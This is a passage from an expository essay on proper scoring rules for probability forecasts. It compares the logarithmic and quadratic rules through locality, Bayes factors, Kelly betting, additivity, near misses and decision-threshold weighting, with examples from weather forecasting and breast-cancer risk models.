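Some philosophers think Beatrice should score better than Amy when the coin lands heads. Joyce proposed in 1998 that if two forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Beatrice's forecast is halfway between Amy's and its mirror image, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so by this principle it is more accurate than Amy's. Joyce argued that a random change in someone's beliefs, as likely to move them away from the truth as towards it, should count as a harm. McCutcheon accepts this for changes in the probability of the actual outcome, which the logarithmic rule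 does penalize on average. But moving probability between two outcomes that didn't happen takes a person neither towards the truth nor away from it. Joyce later treated the principle as optional.

### Why locality leaves only the logarithm

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the theorem in 1966. McCutcheon's short version of the proof needs only some calculus. Suppose a forecast scores $f(x)$ whenever it gave probability $x$ to the actual outcome. With three outcomes, a forecaster who believes $r$ and reports $p$ expects

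$$r_1 f(p_1) + r_2 f(p_2) + r_3 f(p_3).$$

Now let the forecaster move a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected score changes by about $\varepsilon\,[r_1 f'(p_1) - r_2 f'(p_2)]$. Under a proper rule the honest report is already the best one, so at $p = r$ this change must vanish:

$$r_1 f'(r_1) = r_2 f'(r_2).$$

Because the third outcome has the remaining probability, $r_1$ and $r_2$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. So $x f'(x)$ has the same value at 0.7 and 0.9, because both equal its value at 0.05. The same argument works for any two probabilities between 0 and 1, so $x f'(x)$ is a constant $c$. Then $f'(x) = c/x$, and $f(x) = c \ln x$ plus a constant.

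With only two outcomes, $r_2$ must equal $1 - r_1$, so the equation requires only that $x f'(x) = (1-x) f'(1-x)$. Many functions satisfy this, including the quadratic rule, for which $f(x) = -2(1-x)^2$ and $x f'(x) = 4x(1-x)$, which is the same for $x$ and $1-x$. In fact, every rule for two outcomes depends only on the probability of the actual outcome, because that fixes the probability of the other one. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for a yes-or-no event, and many of the laboratory choices that concerned Selten are choices between two actions.

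The original theorem assumed that $f$ is smooth. McCutcheon proves that with three or more outcomes this assumption is unnecessary, as long as a higher probability for the actual outcome always means a lower penalty. With two outcomes, $f$ need not even be smooth. McCutcheon's counterexample is the halved quadratic penalty, $(1-x)^2$, with 1 added for forecasts between one third and two thirds and 3 added for forecasts below one third. The added amounts are the losses of two extra groups of frost farmers, with thresholds of one third and two thirds.

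Bernardo (1979) gives the corresponding result for densities in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. The paper treats the choice of an experiment as a decision problem and shows that choosing the one with the greatest expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. Gneiting and Raftery report Bernardo's argument for locality, that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should matter when judging a scientist's final conclusions. They call this open to debate.

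The theorem also depends on a strict reading of "only the actual outcome". In *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (2012), Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen let the score depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the observed value as well as its height, and find a large class of proper rules. All of these can be calculated without knowing the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) studies a similar relaxation for lists of outcomes, in which the score may also depend on the probabilities of the actual outcome's neighbours. Such rules can depend only on how the forecast divided probability within the neighbourhood, regardless of how much it gave the neighbourhood as a whole, which is not what Bernardo wanted. Still, the logarithmic rule is no longer the only proper choice once locality is loosened slightly. *Minimum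 scoring rule inference* (2014) accordingly describes it as essentially the only proper rule that is strictly local.

### Scores as evidence

The argument from likelihood does apply to yes-or-no events. A theory's total logarithmic score is the logarithm of its likelihood, so the difference between two theories' totals is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between the theories. Gneiting and Raftery credit Good with pointing out the connection in 1952, under the name "weight of evidence".

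Selten's complaint that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to very small probabilities applies equally to Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the strange choice put theory A 11.5 points ahead because A had given it 100,000 times the probability that B had. By Bayes' rule, anyone deciding between the two theories should multiply their odds on A by the same factor.

The quadratic rule can disagree with the Bayes factor about which forecaster did better on the same data. Suppose the event happens on 10 of 1,000 days, and consider the forecasters from the first section who always say 0.01% and 5%. The forecaster who says 0.01% has the better quadratic score, but the Bayes factor favours the 5% forecast by about 95,000 to 1. Each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% forecast by 500, while each day without the event reduces them by only about 5%. Bickel lists as one of the logarithmic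 rule's main advantages that it alone agrees with using Bayes factors to decide how much weight each expert deserves.

McCutcheon makes this agreement a requirement. A theory that gave the observed outcome more probability gains more support from the observation, and McCutcheon thinks accuracy should follow support. Locality follows, because support depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. A referee objected that the argument works only if both forecasts are candidates for the true probabilities, since no observation supports a forecast we know to be wrong. McCutcheon replies that a score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on the scorer's opinion about the true probabilities, so a principle that holds for candidate forecasts must also hold for those we know to be wrong.

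The reply is formally correct, but the referee's point still matters in practice. We can use the Bayes factor of 95,000 to choose between the two forecasts if one of them is right, but both are wrong, since the event happens on 1% of days. A scorer who knows that every theory in the contest is false may care more about which is closer to the facts than about which would be the better bet if it were true. That requires a measure of closeness, and the likelihood is only one candidate.

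Likelihood does help with the other half of Selten's worry, the tiny probability that comes from fixing a parameter such as $\lambda$ in the formula for costly mistakes. When a theory has unknown parameters, the Bayesian calculation averages its predictions over their plausible values. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, Dawid showed in 1984 that for data in time order this amounts to scoring the theory on each observation in turn, using the prediction it would make from the earlier ones. With this averaging, a theory gives a blunder a probability of $10^{-10}$ only if the evidence excludes all the values of $\lambda$ that make blunders more common.

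### Bits and bets

Taking the logarithm to base 2 and dropping the minus sign expresses the penalty in bits. McCutcheon explains the unit with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 1,024. Asking whether the number is above 512 always yields one bit, since either answer doubles the probability of the true number. Asking whether it is above 256 is riskier, because a "no" quadruples that probability and yields two bits, but a "yes", which is three times as likely, yields only 0.415. The average is 0.81 bits, so asking about 512 is better.

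Seeing the weather raises the probability of what happened from the forecast figure to 100%. If a forecaster gave rain a 25% chance and it rains, the probability quadruples and the forecaster learns two bits. The logarithmic penalty is the amount the forecaster still had to learn, so a small penalty means the forecaster already knew a lot. A one-bit lead in average score means that one forecaster gave the actual outcomes, in the geometric average, twice the probability that the other did. Du argues that a lead of 0.1 under the quadratic rule has no interpretation as direct. It is usually interpreted as a difference in squared distance from the true probabilities, which nobody can observe.

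Meteorologists have long divided the average Brier score into three parts, and *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* does the same for the logarithmic score. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster who knows only this frequency has an average penalty of 0.881 bits, which is the uncertainty. Another forecaster says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and rain comes just as often as stated, so the average penalty is 0.734 bits. The reduction of 0.147 bits is the resolution, the information gained by telling wetter days from drier ones. If the second forecaster had said 40% instead of 50%, the penalty would have risen by 0.015 bits, which is the reliability term. Saying 0% instead of 10% would have made that term infinite, whereas under the quadratic rule it would have been 0.01.

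In betting terms, the infinite penalty means losing all one's capital. In the scheme that J. L. Kelly analysed in 1956, a bettor divides their whole capital among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they give them. Suppose the house sets odds that are fair by its own forecast $q$, so that a winning stake on outcome $i$ pays $1/q_i$ times the stake. If outcome $i$ occurs, a bettor with forecast $p$ multiplies their capital by $p_i/q_i$, and so loses everything if $p_i = 0$. The logarithm of the capital changes by $\ln p_i - \ln q_i$, the bettor's logarithmic score minus the house's. Over many bets, a bettor with a higher total score than the house wins money from it.

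Suppose the house gives even odds on an event that happens 60% of the time, and the bettor knows it. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the bettor's best policy at even odds is to stake a fraction $2p-1$ of their capital, here 20%, which has the same effect as putting 60% on one side and 40% on the other. The capital then grows at an average rate of

$$0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + \ln 2 = 0.020$$

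per bet, or about 2%, and after 100 bets it has typically grown about 7.5-fold. Bettors who give an outcome zero probability put nothing on it. If it occurs, they lose everything and have nothing left to win it back with, which is what a score of minus infinity records.

Good and Kelly developed these ideas in the 1950s, and Roulston and Smith brought them to weather forecasting in 2002, calling the logarithmic score "ignorance". *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”* goes further back, to Kant, who connected belief with betting in 1781. The argument is limited because Kelly's bettor stakes everything on every event and reinvests the proceeds, whereas a farmer or a patient who uses a forecast usually can't lose everything by trusting it once. For them, the growth rate of a gambler's capital may measure the wrong thing. Du concedes that users who can specify what a forecast is worth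 to them should score it by that instead, but adds that few can.

### Adding up the parts

A forecaster can break a joint forecast into steps. The probability of rain in both New York and Tokyo is the probability of rain in New York times the probability of rain in Tokyo given rain in New York. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the logarithmic score of the joint forecast equals the sum of the scores for the steps, however one divides the forecast.

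The quadratic rule lacks this property, and McCutcheon shows that the winner can therefore depend on whether independent events are scored separately or jointly. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both consider the cities independent, and it rains in both. With the halved quadratic penalty applied to each city separately, the totals are 0.50 and 0.484, so the second forecaster wins. If the scorer instead treats the four combinations of weather as the outcomes, the quadratic penalties are 0.75 and 0.844, and the first forecaster wins. The logarithmic rule favours the second forecaster both ways, because that forecaster gave rain in both cities a probability of 4/15 and the first gave it 1/4.

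This matters most for large joint forecasts. Scoring McCutcheon's knockout tournament as a single forecast requires all $2^{63}$ probabilities with the quadratic rule, but the logarithmic rule requires only the 63 for the matches that took place. A scorer can apply the quadratic rule match by match, but must then justify dividing the tournament that way rather than another.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the logarithmic score from additivity, locality and strict properness. With three or more outcomes, locality and properness are enough. For yes-or-no events they are not, but a strong form of additivity can be used instead. If a forecast's score depends only on the probability $x$ of what happened, and the score for two independent events together must equal the sum of their separate scores, then $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$. The only reasonable functions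 that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. A weaker form of additivity, which requires only that a forecaster's total be the sum of the scores for separate forecasts, doesn't exclude any scoring rule, since quadratic scores can be added up too.

Benedetti also shows that for single events the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. We can check this by expanding the logarithm around a forecast of 50%, keeping terms up to the square:

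$$-\ln p \approx 2(1-p)^2 + \ln 2 - \tfrac12.$$

The right-hand side is the quadratic penalty for a yes-or-no event plus a constant of 0.19.

| Probability given to what happened | Logarithmic penalty | Quadratic penalty + 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.15 |

A defender of the logarithmic rule sees the quadratic rule as a convenient approximation to it that fails for extreme forecasts. Selten could accept the algebra and still prefer the quadratic rule, because the approximation leaves out the terms he objected to. But the approximation explains why the two rules often agree when forecasts stay away from 0 and 100%.

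Philosophers have also found that the logarithmic rule fits better with some methods of updating beliefs. According to McCutcheon, Leitgeb and Pettigrew showed in 2010 that the quadratic rule conflicts with Jeffrey conditionalization, an extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, and Levinstein showed in 2012 that the logarithmic rule does not. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) finds that one method of choosing new beliefs, by minimizing expected inaccuracy, gives Bayes' rule with the logarithmic measure but not with the quadratic one. The post also identifies a weakness in the logarithmic measure, which is strictly proper only in a weak sense. If a single belief with stated probability $x$ is scored on its own, with a penalty of $-\ln x$ if it is true and nothing if it is false, a person who thinks it 30% likely does best by claiming certainty. Honest reporting is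 the best strategy only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

### A false zero as a refutation

Defenders of the logarithmic rule can use these arguments to answer Selten's complaint that the rule treats a false zero as unforgivable. A theory that gives an outcome zero probability implies that the outcome cannot happen. If it does happen, the theory is false. Its probability falls to zero, and by Bayes' rule no later success can raise it, because zero times any number is zero. Whether the outcome occurs once in a thousand trials or every time affects only how soon we discover that the theory is false. On this view, what Selten called insensitivity is the correct response to a refutation.

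When a score is bounded, the total can hide the fact that a theory has been refuted. Suppose one theory says that a valve never fails, another gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each use, and the valve fails once in 10,000 uses. The failure proves the first theory wrong, but its total quadratic penalty is 2, barely more than the second theory's 1.9998.

Defenders of the logarithmic rule also deny that anyone needs to forecast a probability of zero. Du cites Cromwell's rule, the advice to avoid prior probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and notes that an insurer who believed an event had zero probability would have to insure against it for free. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities that reflect their uncertainty, so that they don't report improbable events as impossible. McCutcheon points out that a person who really assigned an event zero probability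 would go on accepting bets against it even as it kept happening, and might sooner believe they were hallucinating than that they were wrong.

All this assumes that a zero in a forecast means "impossible", and often it doesn't. A forecaster who works in whole percentages will write 0% for a chance of 0.4%. Weather services produce many of their probabilities by running a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and a natural estimate is the share of runs in which the event occurs. Gneiting and Raftery study a system at the University of Washington with five such runs. If an event has a 10% chance in each run, all five will miss it 59% of the time, giving a raw share of zero. Nobody involved believes the event is impossible; the share is zero because there was only enough computing time for a few runs.

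These runs also tend to resemble one another too closely. In the Washington system, over the first half of 2000, the typical error in air pressure forecasts was 1.55 times the typical spread among the runs. The weather therefore falls outside the forecast range more often than the runs imply, and an infinite penalty would mostly reflect a known defect of the method.

Selten's own example is similar. Economists who use Nash equilibrium know that people blunder, but they leave blunders out to keep the theory simple. If two such theories give a blunder zero probability and someone makes it, both get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, however well either predicts the other choices, and their Bayes factor is zero divided by zero. Knowing that a theory has been refuted is useful, but a score is supposed to grade theories, and people go on using refuted theories that are nearly right.

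The best defence of the rule is that the fault lies in the forecast. If the forecaster meant 0.4%, the scorer should ask for 0.4% or agree on a floor in advance. This is reasonable when the forecaster can be asked. With a published theory, however, d'Eon and colleagues object that a scorer who adjusts the forecast is no longer evaluating the original theory.

### Credit for near misses

Atmospheric scientists object to locality for a different reason. Suppose the possible outcomes are cold, cool, mild, warm and hot, and the day turns out warm. Two forecasters both gave "warm" 10%, but one put the remaining 90% on "mild" and the other put it on "cold". The logarithmic rule gives them the same score, although most people would say that the first forecaster was nearly right.

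The quadratic rule also gives them identical scores, with penalties of 1.62 each, as Selten's symmetry axiom requires. So near misses are a reason to doubt locality but don't favor the quadratic rule. A scorer who wants to reward them can give up symmetry and set a penalty of 1 for each step along the scale, as in the earlier table for cold, mild and hot weather. The resulting rule, which meteorologists call the ranked probability score, applies the halved quadratic penalty to each of the questions "cold?", "cool or colder?", "mild or colder?" and "warm or colder?", and adds the results. The penalties are then 0.81 for the forecaster who said "mild" and 2.43 for the one who said "cold".

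The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), used for forecasts of continuous quantities, is popular in meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel contrast it with the logarithmic score, which harshly penalizes a forecast whose density at the observed value is too low, even if the forecast was close overall. The CRPS can also grade the raw results of a few model runs without first fitting a smooth curve to them, which avoids accidental zeros.

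Gneiting and Raftery turned the Washington runs into bell curves and asked how much wider than the spread of the runs the curves should be. The logarithmic score was best at a factor of 2.41, the quadratic at 2.18 and the continuous ranked probability score at 1.62, close to the observed ratio of 1.55. A forecaster scored by the logarithm chooses wider curves to avoid large penalties for surprises.

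Du disputes that the continuous ranked probability score rewards near misses. A given forecast always gets its best score when the outcome falls at its median, the point with half the probability on each side. If the forecast has two separate humps, the median may lie in the gap between them, so the forecaster can get that best score for an outcome they had ruled out. Du also finds that the score's rankings can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. In one example, two wind forecasts change places when they are scored on wind power, which is proportional to the cube of wind speed, instead of on speed. Logarithmic rankings never change like this, because switching from speed to power multiplies the heights of both forecast curves at the outcome by the same factor.

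Du suggests that if near misses deserve credit only because instruments are inaccurate, one can keep the logarithmic rule and blur the forecast by the known measurement error. Measurement can also lead to excessive rewards, because the height of a density has no upper limit and so neither does its logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the quantities took only certain discrete values, so the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to place artificially tall spikes on those values. The problem disappears if forecasts give probabilities for the possible values instead of a density.

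A forecast of "mild" can be useful on a warm day to someone deciding what to wear, but that does not make locality wrong for someone who simply wants to know what is true. Bernardo and Smith, whom Du cites, make the same distinction. They recommend a local proper score for pure inference, where the forecast is judged only against the outcome, and other scores where the forecast serves a practical purpose such as controlling stock.

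## The view that the rule should follow the decision

Bernardo and Smith's division between pure inference and practical use leads to a third position, that no set of axioms can establish one rule as right for everybody. Its proponents treat a score as a stand-in for what the users of a forecast lose by relying on it. The right proper rule then depends on who those users are and how much they have at stake.

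### A shopkeeper who acts at 2%

Suppose a shopkeeper by a river can put up flood barriers for 2 units of money, and a flood without barriers does 100 units of damage. If the chance of a flood is $r$, leaving the barriers down costs $100r$ on average, so she should put them up whenever $r$ is above 2%. In general, a user's threshold for acting is the cost of protection divided by the damage it prevents. Flores and colleagues trace this model to a 1922 article by Angstrom on weather warnings.

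Take the event with a true chance of 1% a day, and the two forecasters who always say 0.01% and 5%. If the event is a flood that would do 100 units of damage to each user, the average daily costs are:

| Cost of protection | User's threshold | Cost of following "0.01%" | Cost of following "5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4% | 1 | 4 |
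| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Users with thresholds between 0.01% and 1% do better with the forecaster who says 5%, and users with thresholds between 1% and 5% do better with the one who says 0.01%. Everyone else does equally well with either. To say which forecaster is better overall, the scorer has to decide how much each user counts. The threshold weight $w(q)$, which earlier described imaginary farmers, now describes how much real users with threshold $q$ count.

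### The users each rule assumes

The quadratic rule gives equal weight to users who start to act at a probability between 1% and 2% and to those who start between 50% and 51%. It gives only a thousandth of its weight to users with thresholds below 0.1%. The logarithmic rule spreads its weight evenly over log-odds, so thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% get more than half as much weight as those between 10% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, they get about one nine-hundredth as much.

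Selten thought that the logarithmic rule gave too much importance to the difference between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$. That difference matters only to users whose thresholds lie between the two numbers, such as someone deciding whether to spend a dollar to avert a possible loss of a million dollars. The logarithmic rule gives these thresholds about as much weight as all those between 0.3% and 99.7%. That is too much for a clinic that prescribes a drug when a patient's risk exceeds 2%. The quadratic rule has the opposite fault for the operator of a large dam, because it gives almost no weight to the thresholds at which the operator acts. On this view, Selten's value judgment is a claim about who uses the forecasts, which one can sometimes check.

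This view partly supports Selten's objection to infinite penalties. If a finite number of people, each with a finite amount to lose, all rely on a forecast of zero, their total loss is finite. No such group's stakes could match the logarithmic rule's weights on thresholds all the way down to zero. But this doesn't favour the quadratic rule over other bounded rules, because the quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally and real users' thresholds need not be spread evenly.

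The weight also has to reflect how much money each user has at stake. Suppose the thresholds are in fact spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every user would suffer the same damage and they differ only in what protection costs them, their total loss gives the quadratic rule. Suppose instead that protection costs everybody 1 and they differ in the damage, so that a user with threshold $q$ stands to lose $1/q$. The penalties are then

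$$-\ln p + p - 1 \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad p \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The penalty for a missed event is now unlimited, although the thresholds haven't changed, because the users with the lowest thresholds now have the most to lose. If protection instead gives every user the same net gain of 1 when the event happens, the penalties are $1-p$ if it happens and $-\ln(1-p) - p$ if it doesn't, so the unlimited penalty is for false alarms. Adding the two rules gives penalties of $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, which is the logarithmic rule.

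Flores and colleagues discuss prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. This case has equal damage and unequal costs of protection, so it fits the quadratic rule. A vaccine that costs everyone the same but prevents an illness that is much more dangerous for some people than for others is closer to the case of equal costs. Decision curve analysis, which medical statisticians use to judge diagnostic models at particular thresholds, assumes equal net gains.

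### Choosing the weights

Buja and colleagues proposed a family of rules for yes-or-no events in which two numbers set the weights:

$$w(q) = q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}.$$

This is the beta family, and its $\alpha$ is unrelated to the parameter of the power rules. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 0$ gives the logarithmic rule, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the quadratic rule up to scale. Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the rule for users who all pay the same for protection, and $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the rule for users who all have the same net gain. The penalty for a missed event is bounded whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, and the penalty for a false alarm is bounded whenever $\beta$ is, so a scorer can bound one penalty and leave the other unbounded.

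When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the average threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ concentrates the weight more closely around it. For users like the shopkeeper we might take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 49$, which gives an average threshold of 2% and puts about 92% of the weight below 5%. We can scale the rule so that the penalty is 1 if the event happens after a forecast of zero. If the event happens after a forecast of $p$, the penalty is then $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 0.995 for a forecast of 0.01%, 0.61 for 1% and 0.08 for 5%. If the event does not happen, the penalty is never more than about 0.02.

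When the true chance is 1%, this rule gives an excess loss of 0.0021 to the forecaster who always says 0.01% and 0.0075 to the one who always says 5%. Raising $\beta$ to 199 lowers the average threshold to 0.5% and changes these losses to 0.0055 and 0.0007, so the 5% forecaster now has the smaller loss.

Buja and colleagues wanted rules matched to the decision mainly for fitting models to data. A simple model usually can't give accurate probabilities everywhere, so the choice of fitting rule determines where it will be accurate. The logarithmic rule puts heavy weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, so it can produce a model that classifies badly at both extremes. Buja and colleagues expect adapted weights to help simple linear models more than flexible ones.

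Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, recommend first choosing the average threshold from the relative severity of false alarms and misses, then trying a few values of $\alpha+\beta$. They treat the sum as roughly how sure the scorer is about that relative severity. If the sum is too large, the rule can barely distinguish some very different forecasts, even though it is strictly proper. With $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 90$, a forecaster who always says 85% gets practically the same score as one who always says 50%.

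### Asymmetric rules

*Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) gives a different reason for uneven weights. Under the usual symmetric rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is 50%, so forecasters in dry climates can score well without any skill. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper rules whose scores measure skill better and are easier to compare between situations. He applied a quadratic one to a large set of rain forecasts.

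We can build a quadratic rule with this property from its curve. Let $c$ be the long-run frequency of the event, fixed in advance, and let

$$G(p) = \frac{(p-c)^2}{c^2} \ \text{ below } c, \qquad G(p) = \frac{(p-c)^2}{(1-c)^2} \ \text{ above } c.$$

Whether or not the event occurs, a forecaster who always reports its frequency, $c$, scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. If $c$ is 10%, each threshold below 10% has 81 times the weight of each threshold above it. A forecast of zero for an event that happens loses $2/c$ points, which is 20 if $c$ is 10% and 200 if $c$ is 1%. A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen loses only about 2.2 points if $c$ is 10%. The penalty is always bounded, but the bound rises as the event becomes rarer.

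The scorer can apply such a rule without knowing any user's costs, since the weights come from the frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery report that Winkler recommended asymmetric rules especially where people had been using skill scores. A rule with a fixed $c$ compares forecasts with a reference forecast, as a skill score does, and remains proper.

### Counting only plausible thresholds

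In 2017 Assel and colleagues objected that the Brier score averages over all decision thresholds, including many that no doctor would consider plausible. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy might set the threshold at a risk of 5% or 20%, but not at 90%. Assel and colleagues preferred net benefit, which decision curve analysis plots for each threshold.

Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit and average loss rank models in the same order at any given threshold. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who have the disease and $R(c)$ is the average loss of users with threshold $c$, measured as in the frost example, net benefit at that threshold is $\pi - R(c)/(1-c)$. The disagreement was only over which thresholds to include, so Flores and colleagues average the loss over a plausible interval from $a$ to $b$.

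Flores and colleagues show that averaging the loss over thresholds between $a$ and $b$ takes almost no extra computation. They raise every forecast below $a$ to $a$, lower every forecast above $b$ to $b$, and calculate the ordinary Brier score. They then adjust the outcomes, written as 0 and 1, in the same way, score them as if they were forecasts, and subtract the result. This removes the part of the penalty that comes from thresholds outside the interval. Dividing by $2(b-a)$ gives the average loss, though they leave out the 2, which doesn't affect any ranking. The same procedure works for the logarithmic rule, with thresholds spread evenly over the log-odds between $a$ and $b$.

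Neither version can give an infinite penalty if $a$ is above 0 and $b$ is below 1, because the first step raises any zero probability to a positive one. Both rules are proper but not strictly proper. With an interval from 1.66% to 3%, someone who believes the risk is 0.5% gets the same score for reporting 0%, 0.5% or 1.5%. A scorer who wants honest forecasts outside the interval can add a small multiple of a strictly proper rule to either one.

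Those limits come from a case study of tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women whose risk is high enough. The traditional threshold was a risk of 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and other authors often cite 2%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without, and two models made with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost models with an internal threshold of 2%. Lower scores are better here:

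| Score | Logistic, both versions | XGBoost | XGBoost trained at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, all thresholds | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Logarithmic, all thresholds | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Logarithmic, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

Over all thresholds, the last model is clearly the worst. Over the thresholds that doctors use, its loss is nearly a fifth lower than the others', and it remained the lowest when Flores and colleagues moved the limits moderately. The quadratic and logarithmic rules agree in both comparisons, so restricting the thresholds mattered more here than the choice of rule. The two rules hardly differ over such a narrow interval. The logarithmic weight at 1.66% is 1.8 times its weight at 3%, while the quadratic weight is the same at both.

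Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on how people will use the model. If each decision is independent and the threshold is known, they recommend net benefit at that threshold, and if the threshold is uncertain, a proper score over the interval of plausible thresholds. Measures that depend only on the order of the forecasts suit cases with a fixed quota, such as a limited number of intensive-care beds. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain interval to a beta distribution of thresholds because practitioners find it hard to say how spread out such a distribution should be.

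Current practice in machine learning is far from this view. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, the share of correct classifications. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Accuracy applies a single threshold of 50%, which treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

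Flores and colleagues assume that acting costs the same whether or not the event would have happened, that a miss costs every user the same, and that users take forecasts at face value. But a shopkeeper who notices that floods follow only one in a hundred forecasts of 5% can leave her barriers down on those days and lose less than the score suggests. They leave forecasts with more than two outcomes to future work. In principle the approach extends to these forecasts, because scoring a forecast by the payoff of the action that looks best under it always gives a proper rule, but the scorer must then specify the payoff of every action under every outcome.

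### Context without costs

Douven also thinks the right rule varies, but for reasons that don't depend on anyone's losses. In his example, three colleagues give probabilities to three possibilities, A, B and C, and C turns out to be true. David says 10%, 50% and 40%, Emma says 50%, 10% and 40%, and Frank says 30%, 30% and 40%. The logarithmic rule gives all three the same score. The quadratic rule ranks Frank first, with David and Emma tied behind him.

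If A, B and C are candidates in an election, it seems right for David and Emma to have equal scores. If they are a student's possible exam grades, David seems to have done best, because he put most of his remaining probability on B, the grade nearest to C. The ranked probability score gives David the smallest penalty, 0.185, compared with 0.225 for Frank and 0.305 for Emma. But this score would make no sense for the election, where the candidates have no natural order. Douven notes that it satisfies Selten's axioms of properness and neutrality but not symmetry or elongation invariance.

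Some philosophers had suggested rewarding near misses by giving more weight to errors on outcomes far from the truth. Douven shows that this can't work with fixed weights, because which outcomes are far away depends on which one is true. He then lets the weights depend on the true outcome and proves that every such rule is improper if it gives more weight to outcomes further from the truth. Under one of these rules, David expects a better score from reporting 14.6%, 54.8% and 30.6% than from reporting what he believes. If he adopts those numbers as his beliefs and keeps repeating the calculation, he eventually arrives at 8.3%, 83.3% and 8.3%. Emma and Frank start from different beliefs but arrive at the same numbers.

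Douven concludes that nobody should use improper rules to check their own beliefs, but he accepts them for some other purposes. For example, a television network can use one to compare the past records of applicants for a weather job, provided the applicants didn't know about the rule when they made their forecasts. So on his view, whether a rule needs to be proper depends on its purpose. An improper rule is harder to accept when the scorer publishes it or uses it repeatedly, because forecasters will learn to adjust their forecasts to get better scores.

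### Unknown users and unwelcome freedom

Proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that scorers must choose a rule to suit the application. They review many rules designed for particular purposes, such as forecasting extreme weather or financial risk.

Often the scorer doesn't know who will use a forecast. Merkle and Steyvers studied forecasts of world events, such as changes of national leaders, which many people might read for many purposes. Johnstone, Jose and Winkler derive scoring rules from a decision maker's own valuation of gains and losses but, as Merkle and Steyvers note, concede that declaring this valuation is difficult or impossible in complex situations or when several people rely on the same forecast.

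Scorers who know nothing about the users might spread the weight evenly, but they must still choose between spreading it over probabilities, as the quadratic rule does, and over log-odds, as the logarithmic rule does. Ignorance about the users is no reason to prefer either scale, so the dispute between the two rules remains. Even limited knowledge helps, though, because being sure that no user would act on a probability below one in a million is enough to rule out an infinite penalty for a missed event.

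A free choice of weights also makes it easy to choose the winner. If one forecast is too low and another too high, one proper rule will favour the first and a different proper rule the second, as the change of $\beta$ from 49 to 199 showed. Merkle and Steyvers found that rankings of real forecasters could change a good deal with the rule, and they note that properness constrains the forecaster much more than the person who picks the rule. An evaluator who has already seen the results can defend almost any verdict by describing users whose needs fit it.

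One remedy is to fix the weights before the outcomes are known. Another is to publish the average loss at every threshold, which software released by Flores and colleagues plots as a curve. Readers can then see which forecaster would have served them better at their own threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, every proper rule for yes-or-no events gives the same ranking, so the evaluator can't manipulate the result by choosing the weights. Using a standard rule avoids the suspicion of cheating, but its weights may not suit any reader.

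The approach is least helpful in the case that prompted Selten's article. When an economist compares two theories of how people play a laboratory game, there may be no cost of protection or damage from which to calculate a threshold. One can still work out the weights that a rule implies for a yes-or-no choice, but they then describe which errors the experimenter considers important. Selten tried to settle which errors matter by asking for equal treatment of opposite mistakes, and defenders of the logarithm by asking how far the data support each theory. Someone who later uses the winning theory to design an auction will have costs and thresholds, but the experimenter usually can't know them when scoring the theories.

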